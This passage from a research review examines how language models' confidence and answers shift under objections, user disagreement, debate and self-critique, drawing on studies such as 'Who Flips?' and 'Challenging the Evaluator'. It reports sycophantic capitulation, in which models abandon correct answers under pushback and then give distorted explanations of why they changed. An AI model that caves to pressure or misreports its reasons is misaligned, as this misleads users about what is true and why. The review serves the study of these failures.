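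The researchers also gave models ten-sentence arguments written by the other models. These were about as effective as a model's own, with average cave rates of 48.6% and 50.2%. Which model received the argument explained 77% of the variation in cave rates, and which model wrote it explained 12%. The three most stable models wrote the most persuasive wrong arguments. When the researchers selected, for each question, the argument that had changed the most models' answers, the average cave rate rose to 61.5%. They released these arguments as a test set called MAXFLIP.

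All of these figures come from models with their reasoning modes turned off, and reasoning might help a model find the fault in a wrong argument. The researchers also challenged only right answers, so the results don't show how often a model would correct a wrong one. A model that abandons 20% of its right answers might still become more accurate overall if it is often wrong and good arguments usually correct it.

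### What a change of answer says about confidence

The models in *Who Flips?* never stated their confidence, and the cave rate is a crude substitute for it. A model will probably keep its answer even if an argument lowers its confidence from 95% to 60%. Confidence could therefore have changed with length even though the average cave rate stayed flat.

Stated confidence can also stay the same when an answer changes, so a model may report 98% confidence in one answer and then 98% in a different one. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, three identical assertions could make a model abandon a right answer with almost no change in its reported confidence. No model's average confidence moved by more than eight points in any condition.

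Asking a model to state its confidence may make its answers less stable. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, had a persuader send models a series of messages. In 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, models gave in more easily when they also had to state their confidence. The cave rates in *Who Flips?* may therefore be too low for prompts that also ask for confidence.

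That study also comes closer to varying the number of objections, because the persuasive messages accumulated. Confidence fell step by step in the cases where the model eventually changed its belief. But looking only at those cases almost guarantees a decline, so the pattern doesn't show that a fifth message has more effect than a first. Zong and colleagues ran five rounds of self-critique, each adding to the criticism the model had already written, but they did not control the number of objections.

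Length alone seems to have little effect on confidence during ordinary reasoning. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared responses with short and long reasoning and found nearly identical average confidence. If the same is true of objections, a longer list should change confidence only through its content, but nobody has tested this with objections.

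### When a model won't argue the other side

If a model refuses to argue against an answer, that might be evidence for the answer, just as it can be when a person looks for objections and finds none. In the first stage of *Who Flips?*, models could decline to defend a wrong option if they couldn't produce any reasoning for it. The researchers compared refusals on questions the model answered correctly with refusals on questions it got wrong.

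The last two columns of the table start from an assumed confidence of 80% and apply Bayes' theorem to each model's two refusal rates.

| Model | Refusals when its answer was right | Refusals when its answer was wrong | Confidence after a refusal | Confidence after an argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 43.3% | 79% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.1% | 17.1% | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.3% | 6.1% | 89% | 79% |
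| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.4% | 4.9% | 82% | 80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | too few to say | 80% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.0% | 2.0% | 91% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 14.0% | 8.1% | 87% | 79% |

GPT-5.1 defended almost every wrong option, so you can't tell whether its answer is right from whether it can write an objection. The same is nearly true of the other six models, whose confidence should change by only about one point after they write an argument.

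Refusals are more informative for some models. Qwen3.5 4B refused twice as often when its answer was right as when it was wrong, so a refusal would justify raising confidence in its answer from 80% to 89%. The 80% starting point is realistic, because the model's overall refusal rate of 11.0% implies that it answered about 79% of the questions correctly. But refusals are rare, so most answers would not benefit. For Llama 3.1 8B, which refused most often, a refusal is very slight evidence that the answer is wrong.

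Even the 89% figure is uncertain, because the models argued only for options that the answer key marked wrong. When a model had missed a question, one of those options was its own answer, which it would presumably defend willingly. If Qwen3.5 4B never refused to defend its own answer, all its refusals on missed questions concerned the other two options, and its refusal rate for those was about 9.2%. A refusal would then justify only 84% confidence. However, the study didn't test arguments for the correct option, which are the most useful objections when a model's answer is wrong. Those arguments may be easier to write, in which case a failure to write one would be stronger evidence for the model's answer than these data suggest.

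A model may also refuse for reasons that have little to do with the merits of the answer. Its training might discourage it from writing falsehoods, or it might be unable to meet the ban on hedging. Nikeghbal and colleagues conclude that refusals are only weakly related to whether a model knows the answer. Refusals also don't predict how well a model resists arguments, since Llama 3.1 8B both refused and gave in most often. A model allowed to report that it found no serious objection has a different task, and its reports could be more informative than refusals or less so.

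### One objection, a fixed number or an open request

The shortest option is to ask for only the strongest objection. This takes little compute, gives the model no reason to pad a list, and makes the two sides easy to compare. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025) used this kind of prompt to decide which questions were worth a debate between several models. The model justified its answer, argued for a plausible alternative, and gave its confidence in each. Similar confidence in both suggested that the model was uncertain, while a clear difference suggested that a debate would not change the answer.

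A small classifier chose the questions for debate using 41 features drawn from those confidences and the wording. The system used up to 92% fewer tokens than the methods it was compared with and raised accuracy by up to 13.5%. Fan and colleagues found that confidence alone did not reliably predict when a debate would help, because wrong answers often had high confidence too. Their main results don't show how much of the benefit came from the counterargument.

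A model required to raise an objection will write one even if no good one exists, and a bad objection can be convincing. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a geometry problem in which one model correctly answered that 17 different circles were possible. A second model objected that some of the circles must coincide, citing a theorem that did not support this. After this single objection, the first model changed its answer to 7.

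A larger quota makes it less likely that the model stops after an obvious objection and misses the decisive one. It also keeps the amount of text similar from question to question, which is useful in experiments. However, a model that has only two good objections must invent eight more if asked for ten. If it instead reports only two, it might wrongly treat the shortfall as support for its answer.

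Research on code review suggests that asking a model to do more can lead it to raise false objections. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models rejected more correct programs when they had to explain their verdict and propose a fix. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the comparison with six newer models and found a smaller increase in false rejections, 5.4 percentage points compared with an average of 18.8 in the original study.

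Some programs labeled correct turned out to have faults. With corrected labels, models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain and fix. The share of faulty programs they accepted hardly changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%. In 100 programs of which 10 are faulty, the longer task would therefore wrongly reject about two more correct programs and catch almost no additional faulty ones. Neither prompt required the model to find a fault, so requiring a set number of objections might have a larger effect. The longer task did produce useful explanations when a program was faulty, and 93% of the proposed fixes passed the tests.

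Asking a model to look again doesn't necessarily uncover more real errors either. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had models review 30 pieces of work with about five known errors each. A single review in the session that had produced the work found an average of 1.4 errors, and 26% of its findings were real. With a second pass, the model found 1.1, and 21% of its findings were real. A single review in a new session also found 1.4 errors, with fewer false findings.

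The remaining option is to ask for every serious objection the model can find and allow it to report none. Of the three requests, only this one allows the number of objections to help distinguish wrong answers from right ones, because the model can list more objections to wrong answers. *PRISM* (2026), a test of systems that review scientific papers, suggests that long lists needn't contain many invented faults. The most exhaustive system found 64% of the critical flaws in a pooled list, compared with 31% for human reviews. At least 3.6% of the flaws it reported were invented, compared with at least 16.2% for another system. The systems differed in many ways besides how many flaws they looked for, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an open request.

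The best evidence that also measures confidence comes from Kaddour and colleagues, who told models to look for bugs without saying how many to find. This instruction lowered Claude's ECE from 0.37 to 0.24, a larger drop than GPT's, and gave the best calibration of the methods they tried. It also raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52. They did not compare it with asking for a fixed number of bugs.

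An open request for objections helps only if the model can reply that it found none. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave twelve models pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. Suppose two reviewers each miss 3.5% of faulty designs, and a design has an 80% chance of being correct. An objection should lower that chance to 8% if the reviewer rejects 2% of correct designs, but only to 71% if it rejects 59%. Approval from either reviewer should raise it to about 98% or 99%.

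For most uses, it seems best to start with an open request for objections that allows the answer "none", then ask which objection is strongest. If a model almost always finds something in trials on questions with known answers, as GPT-5.1 did when told to argue for a wrong option, the list adds little, and asking only for the strongest objection takes less compute. Requiring five or ten objections has the weakest support, because it encourages the model to invent them and no study has found that it improves confidence. This advice rests on indirect evidence, and a direct comparison of the three requests could overturn it.

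## Who raises the objection: the model, a user or an opponent

A model may treat the same objection differently depending on who seems to have written it. In the experiment by Nikeghbal and colleagues, models abandoned more correct answers when they were told the opposing argument was their own. The supposed author of the answer also matters, as does whether the model is reviewing the answer, defending it in a debate, or discussing it with a user who disagrees.

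### Confidence in its own answers

A chat model receives a conversation as messages labelled by sender, such as the user or the assistant (the model itself). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used these labels to test whether models are more confident in answers that seem to be their own. They put the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was in the answer.

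They measured confidence with P(True), with a stated percentage, and with a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers between 0 and 1. The table shows how many points higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own. Every row except the last is an average over six open-weight models.

| Questions | P(True) | Stated percentage | Phrase |
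|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, no options listed | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, multiple choice, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Its size varies between models. On the multiple-choice questions, the stated percentage rose by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but by less than two for Llama 3.1 70B.

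One weakness of the multiple-choice test is that the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it would not have chosen. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), which may account for part of the gap. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when the same questions had no listed options.

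Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used answers that the model had chosen itself. They asked their main model, Gemma 3 12B, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. A second prompt then either showed the model its answer or replaced it with "xx", and asked for a final choice. The model had no access to its first answer unless the prompt included it, so hiding the answer removed it completely, which experimenters can't do with people. The researchers measured confidence from the token probabilities, after adjusting them to match accuracy on a large set of similar questions.

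When the second prompt hid the model's answer and gave no advice, its average confidence in its original choice stayed where it should have been. When the prompt showed the answer, confidence was 21 points too high and the model never changed its choice, although the prompt added no new information. The effect disappeared when the prompt labeled the visible answer as coming from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed its choice about as often with the answer visible (33%) as with it hidden (31%).

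The researchers also used a much easier task, picking the even number from a pair. When they replaced the model's answer with the wrong one and still presented it as the model's own, the model rejected it 74.5% of the time. It changed its real answers only 8.8% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. Presenting an answer as the model's own therefore seems to raise its confidence in that answer without preventing it from rejecting an obvious mistake.

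Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose reducing overconfidence by putting the model's answer in the user's message before asking for a confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this lowered average ECE by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. The method requires no training and works with closed models. However, three of every four answers were wrong, so lowering confidence in every answer would have produced much of this improvement. A lot of overconfidence also remained. Average confidence in the four options still added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on the method, although only one option could be right.

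Adding a counterargument step often unintentionally changes who appears to have written the answer. If a prompt quotes the model's answer as "a proposed answer" and asks what is wrong with it, confidence may fall because the answer no longer seems to be the model's own, even if the objections are worthless. Isolating the effect of the objections requires a comparison with a prompt that presents the answer in the same way but doesn't ask for objections. The neutral reviews by Mei and colleagues were this kind of comparison. They raised confidence, so moving an answer to a new session doesn't always lower it.

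### Arguing to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) studied how having to answer an opponent's objections affects a model's confidence. They ran 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten models, on six policy proposals such as a carbon market shared by the G20 countries. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each of its speeches, a model privately rated its confidence in winning from 0 to 100.

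The researchers then had each model debate a copy of itself, varying what they told it. Each row of the table averages results from 120 debaters.

| Debate | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 10.3 points |
| Two copies of a model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 11.1 points |
| Copies, told that each has exactly a 50% chance | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 7.1 points |
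| Copies, told that the opponent is highly skilled | 63.9% | 67.5% | 70.6% | 6.7 points |
| Copies, told to consider why the opponent could win | 67.0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 3.1 points |
| Copies, told to reason from other perspectives | 71.0% | 74.4% | 76.7% | 5.7 points |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' confidence should average 50%. By the end of the debates between different models, it averaged 83%, and in 37 of the 60 debates both sides put their chances above 75%. AI judges awarded about 72% of these debates to the side opposing the proposal. A model on that side could therefore reasonably have been confident, but its opponent should have expected to lose.

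The order of the speeches doesn't explain the rise either. Models stated their confidence before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so at the first measurement they had seen one speech of their own and none of their opponent's, and at the last they had seen three of their own and two of their opponent's. They were most confident at the end, even though their information had been most one-sided at the start.

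Models also differed in how their confidence changed during debates. Against other models, Gemma 3 27B's confidence that it would win rose from 67.5% to 88.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 65.4% to 64.0%. When o3-mini debated a copy of itself and knew that it had an even chance of winning, it stated 50% at both the beginning and the end.

These figures measure confidence in winning, and a debater can expect to win with a false claim or lose with a true one. The proposals had no correct answer, and the researchers assigned the sides. A model could have become more confident of winning while becoming less confident that its side was right. The figures are also imperfect as probabilities because the researchers collected them as bets, and the most profitable bet under their rules generally differed from the debater's true chance of winning.

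The instruction to consider why the opponent could win is the closest to a counterargument step. Prasad and Nguyen recommend it because confidence rose by only three points, compared with 11 in ordinary debates between copies. But these debaters started three points more confident, so they finished only five points lower, and were still 20 points too confident. Debaters told to reason from other perspectives also had a smaller rise, but they finished slightly more confident than those given no such instruction. Both instructions therefore look more effective than they were when judged by the rise alone. The first instruction also asked models to think about why they would win, and people who list reasons on both sides seldom become better calibrated.

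None of these debates included a comparison between defending a position and reviewing it, so they don't prove that the role of debater causes the rise in confidence. They do show that repeated objections needn't lower a model's confidence when its task is to answer them. Telling a model to rebut objections first is therefore risky if they are meant to inform a probability. People can also become more certain of an opinion after they believe they have refuted a strong attack on it.

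### When a user disagrees

Models often give in to users too readily. Early tests challenged a model's answer without giving a reason. In the FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues, first posted in 2023, these challenges always reduced overall accuracy. The same year, Sharma and colleagues found that models changed their answers to match what users seemed to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophantic capitulation is giving up an answer because someone disagreed rather than because of the merit of what they said.

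The question "Are you sure?" contains no argument, but it can still be evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, and users ask "Are you sure?" after 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. By Bayes' theorem, the question should lower the model's confidence to 50%. If an experimenter asks it after every answer, the question carries no information, and confidence should stay at 80%. The model can't distinguish these cases, so such experiments can't show whether a fall in confidence is a reasonable response to the user's doubt or mere deference.

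#### The same argument in different forms

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) kept the content of the objection the same but changed how it was presented to the model. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions from five sets and collected cases in which two models disagreed. They then showed one model the other's answer, either as a follow-up message from the user or beside its own answer with instructions to choose the more accurate one. The table shows how often models abandoned a right answer, with averages across all eight models.

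| How the model saw the wrong answer | Average cave rate | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own answer | 31.1% | 13.4% | 43.4% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 45.2% | 23.5% | 80.3% |
| Follow-up with half the reasoning removed | 34.3% | 9.6% | 62.3% |
| Follow-up with the answer only | 16.4% | 10.1% | 34.5% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 42.5% | 10.2% | 88.9% |
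| "The answer should be C" | 75.7% | 46.6% | 97.5% |

Models abandoned correct answers more often when the full counterargument came in a follow-up message than when both answers appeared together. The only exception was GPT-4o mini, which abandoned them 26.8% of the time after a follow-up and 35.7% of the time when the answers appeared together. The follow-up used impersonal language and asked the model to assess the reasoning, without saying that the user agreed with it. The higher rate after a follow-up may therefore have more to do with the argument arriving later in the conversation than with a tendency to please the user.

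The last rows provide better evidence of deference. "The answer should be C" contains no more argument than the impersonal message that gave only the answer, but the average cave rate was 59 points higher. Some of that gap may come from models reading the sentence as an instruction. The impersonal message also told them to consider their earlier analysis, which may have encouraged them to keep their answers. For GPT-4.1, the polite question in the fifth row had almost exactly the same effect as the impersonal answer, so a personal tone alone doesn't always add pressure.

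The quality of an argument still mattered. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the reasoning on both sides in 319 cases. When models changed their answers, the opposing argument scored slightly higher on average than their own. When they kept their answers, their own argument scored clearly higher. Models were also more likely to abandon wrong answers than right ones in every form of the test.

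The explanation a model gives after changing its answer is an unreliable account of why it changed. Laban and colleagues found that older models often apologised. The models in this study seldom did, and instead distorted or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer. Someone who read only the final message could easily conclude that the user had made a good point.

Kim and Khashabi's results support comparing both answers side by side in a new session when a system has to weigh a user's objection. This format had the best balance of corrections and mistakes of all those they tried. However, they recorded only changes of answer, so we can't tell from their results whether it would also improve the model's confidence estimates.

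#### Advice of known quality

Judging whether a model overreacts to disagreement requires knowing how much weight the disagreement deserves. Kumaran and colleagues told the model that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other option. They invented this adviser, so they could freely vary its advice and stated accuracy.

If the adviser's errors are independent of the model's, Bayes' theorem determines how far confidence should fall. When an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a model that is 80% confident, the model's confidence should fall to 63%. The model should still keep its answer, because switching makes sense only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's initial confidence.

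When Gemma couldn't see its original answer, it lowered its confidence 2.6 times as much as the advice warranted. In the example, its confidence would fall from 80% to about 37%, and Gemma would switch answers. The next table shows the initial confidence at which Gemma switched half the time.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence at which switching should be even | Confidence at which it was |
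|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure chance) | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, the adviser was right half the time on two-option questions, so its advice provided no information. The model was told that 50% was chance, yet it often gave up answers it was substantially confident in. Advice that agreed with the model raised its confidence by only about 10% more than it should have.

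When the model could see its own answer, it switched after opposing advice 39% of the time, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Its final confidence in the original answer was about nine points too high when the answer was visible and 30 points too low when it was hidden. The model still overreacted to the advice when it saw its answer, but the confidence it gained from seeing it more than offset this. A prompt that removes ownership bias could therefore lead a model to overcorrect if it also includes objections.

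Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o overreact to opposing advice. They argue that sycophancy can't fully explain their results, because a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to agreement. The advice came from another model, though, and disagreement from a user may put more pressure on the model to change its answer.

#### A user or somebody else

If an opinion is evidence, it should carry some weight no matter who holds it. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) used this idea to separate evidence from deference. They asked models to estimate probabilities for how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was socially acceptable in a given country. Each question came in three versions: one with no opinion, one saying that a named person believed in a particular outcome, and one saying "I believe" it. If the estimate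 shifts more in the third version than in the second, the extra shift is a response to the user.

The researchers measured shifts in log odds, which are easier to understand as changes to an estimate that starts at 50%. With GPT-4o mini, a named third party's opinion would on average move that estimate to about 58%, and the user's opinion would move it to 60%. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the third party's opinion would move it to 48% and the user's to 63%. If the researchers had tested only the user's opinion, they would have found similar shifts in both models and attributed them to sycophancy, even though most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurs with a third party's opinion.

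The comparison isn't perfect. A user who describes a situation may know more about it than a stranger identified only by a first name, so giving the user's opinion some extra weight could be reasonable. Mentioning someone else's opinion might also hint at the user's own. The users in this study gave their opinions with the question, not as objections to an answer the model had already given.

Atwell and colleagues also checked whether deference made the models less rational, judging each model by its own probabilities. Suppose a model assigns an outcome a 40% chance, and estimates that a new piece of evidence is 60% likely if the outcome happens and 30% likely if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence should raise its estimate to 57%. If the estimate rises to 70%, a user who expects the outcome to happen may push it further from 57%, but if it rises only to 45%, the same user may push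 it closer.

The results largely matched this arithmetic. The user's opinion increased a model's error when the model had overreacted to the evidence, and almost always reduced it when the model had underreacted. Across all questions, the effects were small and went in both directions. Pushback could accidentally improve an overconfident model's calibration in the same way.

One attempt to train away the problem had an unintended effect. After training on its most consistent estimates, the smallest Llama model no longer treated users' opinions very differently from other people's, mainly because it had become much more responsive to other people's. Before training, a user's opinion would have moved a 50% estimate to 76%, and another person's would have moved it to 49%. After training, a user's would have moved it to 68% and another person's to 66%.

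Giving a persuader authority can make a model more or less likely to abandon a correct answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, models that had answered yes-or-no questions correctly received up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. When a note gave the persuader a supervisory role, Llama 3.3 70B resisted on 32% of factual questions, down from 45% without the note. The same kind of note raised Mistral 7B's resistance from 9% to 27%.

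### Words that change confidence

Objections also tend to add words such as "perhaps" and "mistake" to a model's reasoning, and these words could lower its confidence whether or not the objections are sound. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* examined the reasoning of seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. It used regression to find phrases of one to five words associated with higher or lower confidence, measured from the probability of the answer token.

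In one DeepSeek model, "consider", "perhaps" and "really stuck" were associated with lower confidence, while "looking" and "option" were associated with higher confidence. But some longer phrases that included "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence. Most phrases that predicted confidence were poor predictors of whether the answer was right.

Such a correlation could arise because harder questions produce both doubtful language and lower confidence. To test for a causal effect, the researchers told models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. ECE fell in six of the seven models and stayed the same in the other. In Nemotron, it fell from 0.415 to 0.334.

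They also told models to use the same phrases. ECE fell in five of the seven models, although this instruction should have made calibration worse. In Phi-4 mini, ECE fell from 0.285 to 0.128 when the model had to avoid the phrases and to 0.132 when it had to use them. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from adding any instruction about wording. Accuracy also affects ECE, and it changed greatly in some cases. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 27% to 50% when it had to avoid the phrases.

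Another test avoided this problem by making the phrases less probable as the model wrote, without any new instruction. This reduced ECE in several models while mostly preserving accuracy, so the wording probably has some effect. Banning the phrases outright didn't reliably help, and it made Qwen2.5 much less accurate.

If doubtful wording alone can lower a model's confidence, weak objections could lower it about as much as good ones. One way to check is to give the model objections to a different question, written in the same style, and see whether its confidence still falls.

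### Objections written before a user pushes back

A model that has already listed objections to its answer could plausibly be either better able to respond to a user who disagrees or more likely to give in.

Considering objections in advance should help when the user later raises one of them. Suppose a model starts at 90% confidence, lists objections to its answer and settles on 75%. If the user then repeats one of those objections, the model learns almost nothing new, and its confidence should stay close to 75%. The debaters who had to consider why their opponent could win offer slight support for this, because their average confidence didn't collapse after they read the opponent's arguments. But they had been told to win, which is a different task from discussing a factual answer.

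An explicit warning can also make models more resistant to persuasion. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, the researchers selected questions on which a model had given in at least once, then told it to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments. Average resistance rose from 60% to 95% for GPT-4o mini and from 13% to 39% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 39% to 42% for the smaller Qwen2.5 model. All the persuasion in this test favoured a wrong answer, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. The warning might make models just as resistant to a user who is right.

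There is more evidence for softening, although it is also indirect. Models in the same study usually gave in more easily when they had to state their confidence, sometimes much more easily. On questions about hate speech, the smaller Qwen2.5 model's resistance fell from 61% to 5%. But Mistral 7B became 36 points more resistant on factual questions. The researchers suggest that stating a confidence may expose doubts that would otherwise have stayed out of the conversation. A list of objections exposes doubts much more directly, and it remains in the model's input when the user replies.

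Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest another way this could happen. Gemma rarely changed its answer when its confidence was above a certain threshold and almost always changed it when its confidence was below. If a list of objections lowered its confidence from 98% to 85%, opposing advice from an adviser who is right 70% of the time would probably change its answer, even though 85% confidence would justify keeping it. Asking for counterarguments could therefore improve the model's calibration at first but cause it to abandon more correct answers later in the conversation.

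After a model has listed objections to its own answer, a new and sound objection from a user should lower its confidence, while bare disagreement should lower it only as much as the user's reliability justifies. If the user repeats an objection already on the list and the model's confidence falls as much as it would for a new one, the model is counting the same evidence twice.

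## Letting the model change its answer after criticism

If a model can change its answer after criticism, and not only its confidence, a bad objection can lead it to replace a right answer with a wrong one. A good objection can also lead it to correct a mistake that lower confidence would only have marked as doubtful.

### What has changed since 2023

Early studies reported large gains from having a model criticise and revise its own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains depended on using the answer key to stop revision once an answer was right, which kept the model from replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When the model had to decide whether to keep its answer, one round of self-critique lowered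 its accuracy to 38.1%.

The losses were usually smaller. On school mathematics, two rounds of criticism and revision lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.9% to 74.7% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the critique request on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and each one lowered accuracy. They concluded that the models couldn't reliably judge whether their reasoning was right.

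They also found that one apparent gain from self-critique came from a poor first prompt. The task was to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the critique stage made it clear that every concept had to appear. Once the first prompt included this requirement, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts, and self-critique lowered that to 75.1%.

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models often notice their mistakes as they work. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted an error in the opening of a model's solution and let the model continue. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, still solved 89.3% of school mathematics problems, compared with 96.4% without the error. Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the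 much smaller Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%.

### A model's own errors and the same errors from outside

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it, or because it has the knowledge but fails to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. If the model corrects the mistake only when it is in the user's message, it had the knowledge to fix its own answer but didn't use it.

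Tsui measures a model's blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of its success rate when the mistake is its own to its success rate when the mistake is the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 21% of the time after its own mistake and 60% of the time after the user's has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

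Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, without any objection or hint about what was wrong. For Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off, accuracy across the three test sets rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on. Training data probably explains much of this. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while in two large reasoning datasets the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on only 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

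The 64.5% figure applies to planted mistakes, which may be easier to spot than the ones models make themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Plausible errors are also harder to reject. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model changed its answer 99% of the time when the wrong answer it was shown was unrelated to the question, but 75% of the time when it was plausible.

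Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar contrast in reasoning models. They inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the models' reasoning. Three models distilled from R1 openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of school mathematics problems. In 55% to 78% of problems, the models gave the right final answer even though their written reasoning ended at a wrong result. Their written reasoning therefore doesn't show every mistake they corrected.

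Without planted mistakes, the models rarely recovered in this way. They reached a correct final answer after faulty reasoning in at most 1.9% of all problems. Because faulty reasoning was itself rare, the recovery rate among faulty cases is more informative. It ranged from zero to about 11%, close to Tsui's result for natural errors.

Phan and colleagues made the models more critical by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity. This raised error detection on olympiad-level mathematics by about five points, but it sometimes made a model flag correct reasoning as mistaken.

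Many reasoning models gain little from further checking after they reach an answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that reflections after a model's first candidate answer mostly confirmed it, and usually fewer than 2% of them turned a wrong answer into a right one. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied changes of course during reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B changed course in about 2.5% of its attempts, and its accuracy in those attempts was 45 points lower than in the rest. Most of that gap arose because models change course on hard problems, but 6.6 points remained after the researchers controlled for the problem.

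### Room to reconsider

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested whether the length of a model's reply affects what it does after a challenge. Three sizes of Qwen3 and one OLMo-2 model answered four-option questions. The user then wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", whether or not the answer was right. The model could reply freely up to a length limit, and Lee then read its final choice from the token probabilities of the four answer letters.

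The questions came from MMLU and from ARC, a set of school science questions. The table gives the main comparisons, with 95% margins of error for the change in accuracy.

| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | First accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Cave rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | −1.3 (−3.3 to +0.6) | 8.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | +5.7 (+2.9 to +8.5) | 13.6% | 43.2% |
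| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | −2.6 (−5.1 to −0.3) | 13.0% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | +3.8 (+0.9 to +6.8) | 12.6% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | −0.1 (−1.7 to +1.3) | 3.6% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | +3.9 (+2.1 to +5.9) | 3.6% | 49.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0% | +1.2 (−2.8 to +5.2) | 16.9% | 27.3% |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | +2.2 (−2.2 to +6.6) | 19.7% | 33.7% |
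| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | −1.2 (−4.8 to +2.4) | 12.8% | 36.8% |

On 1,000 MMLU questions with short replies, Qwen3-4B corrected about 42 wrong answers and abandoned 55 right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With long replies, it abandoned more right answers (90) but corrected far more wrong ones (147). A test that cuts replies short and counts only abandoned answers would miss nearly all of the benefit.

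Even with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 6% of Qwen3-4B's replies were cut off. The model abandoned 38.7% of its right answers in those replies, compared with 12.4% in the replies it finished. Harder questions probably need longer replies, so this gap may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. OLMo-2 never changed its answer when it had to choose a letter immediately, but when it could write full replies to the MMLU questions, it began 80% of them by conceding to the user.

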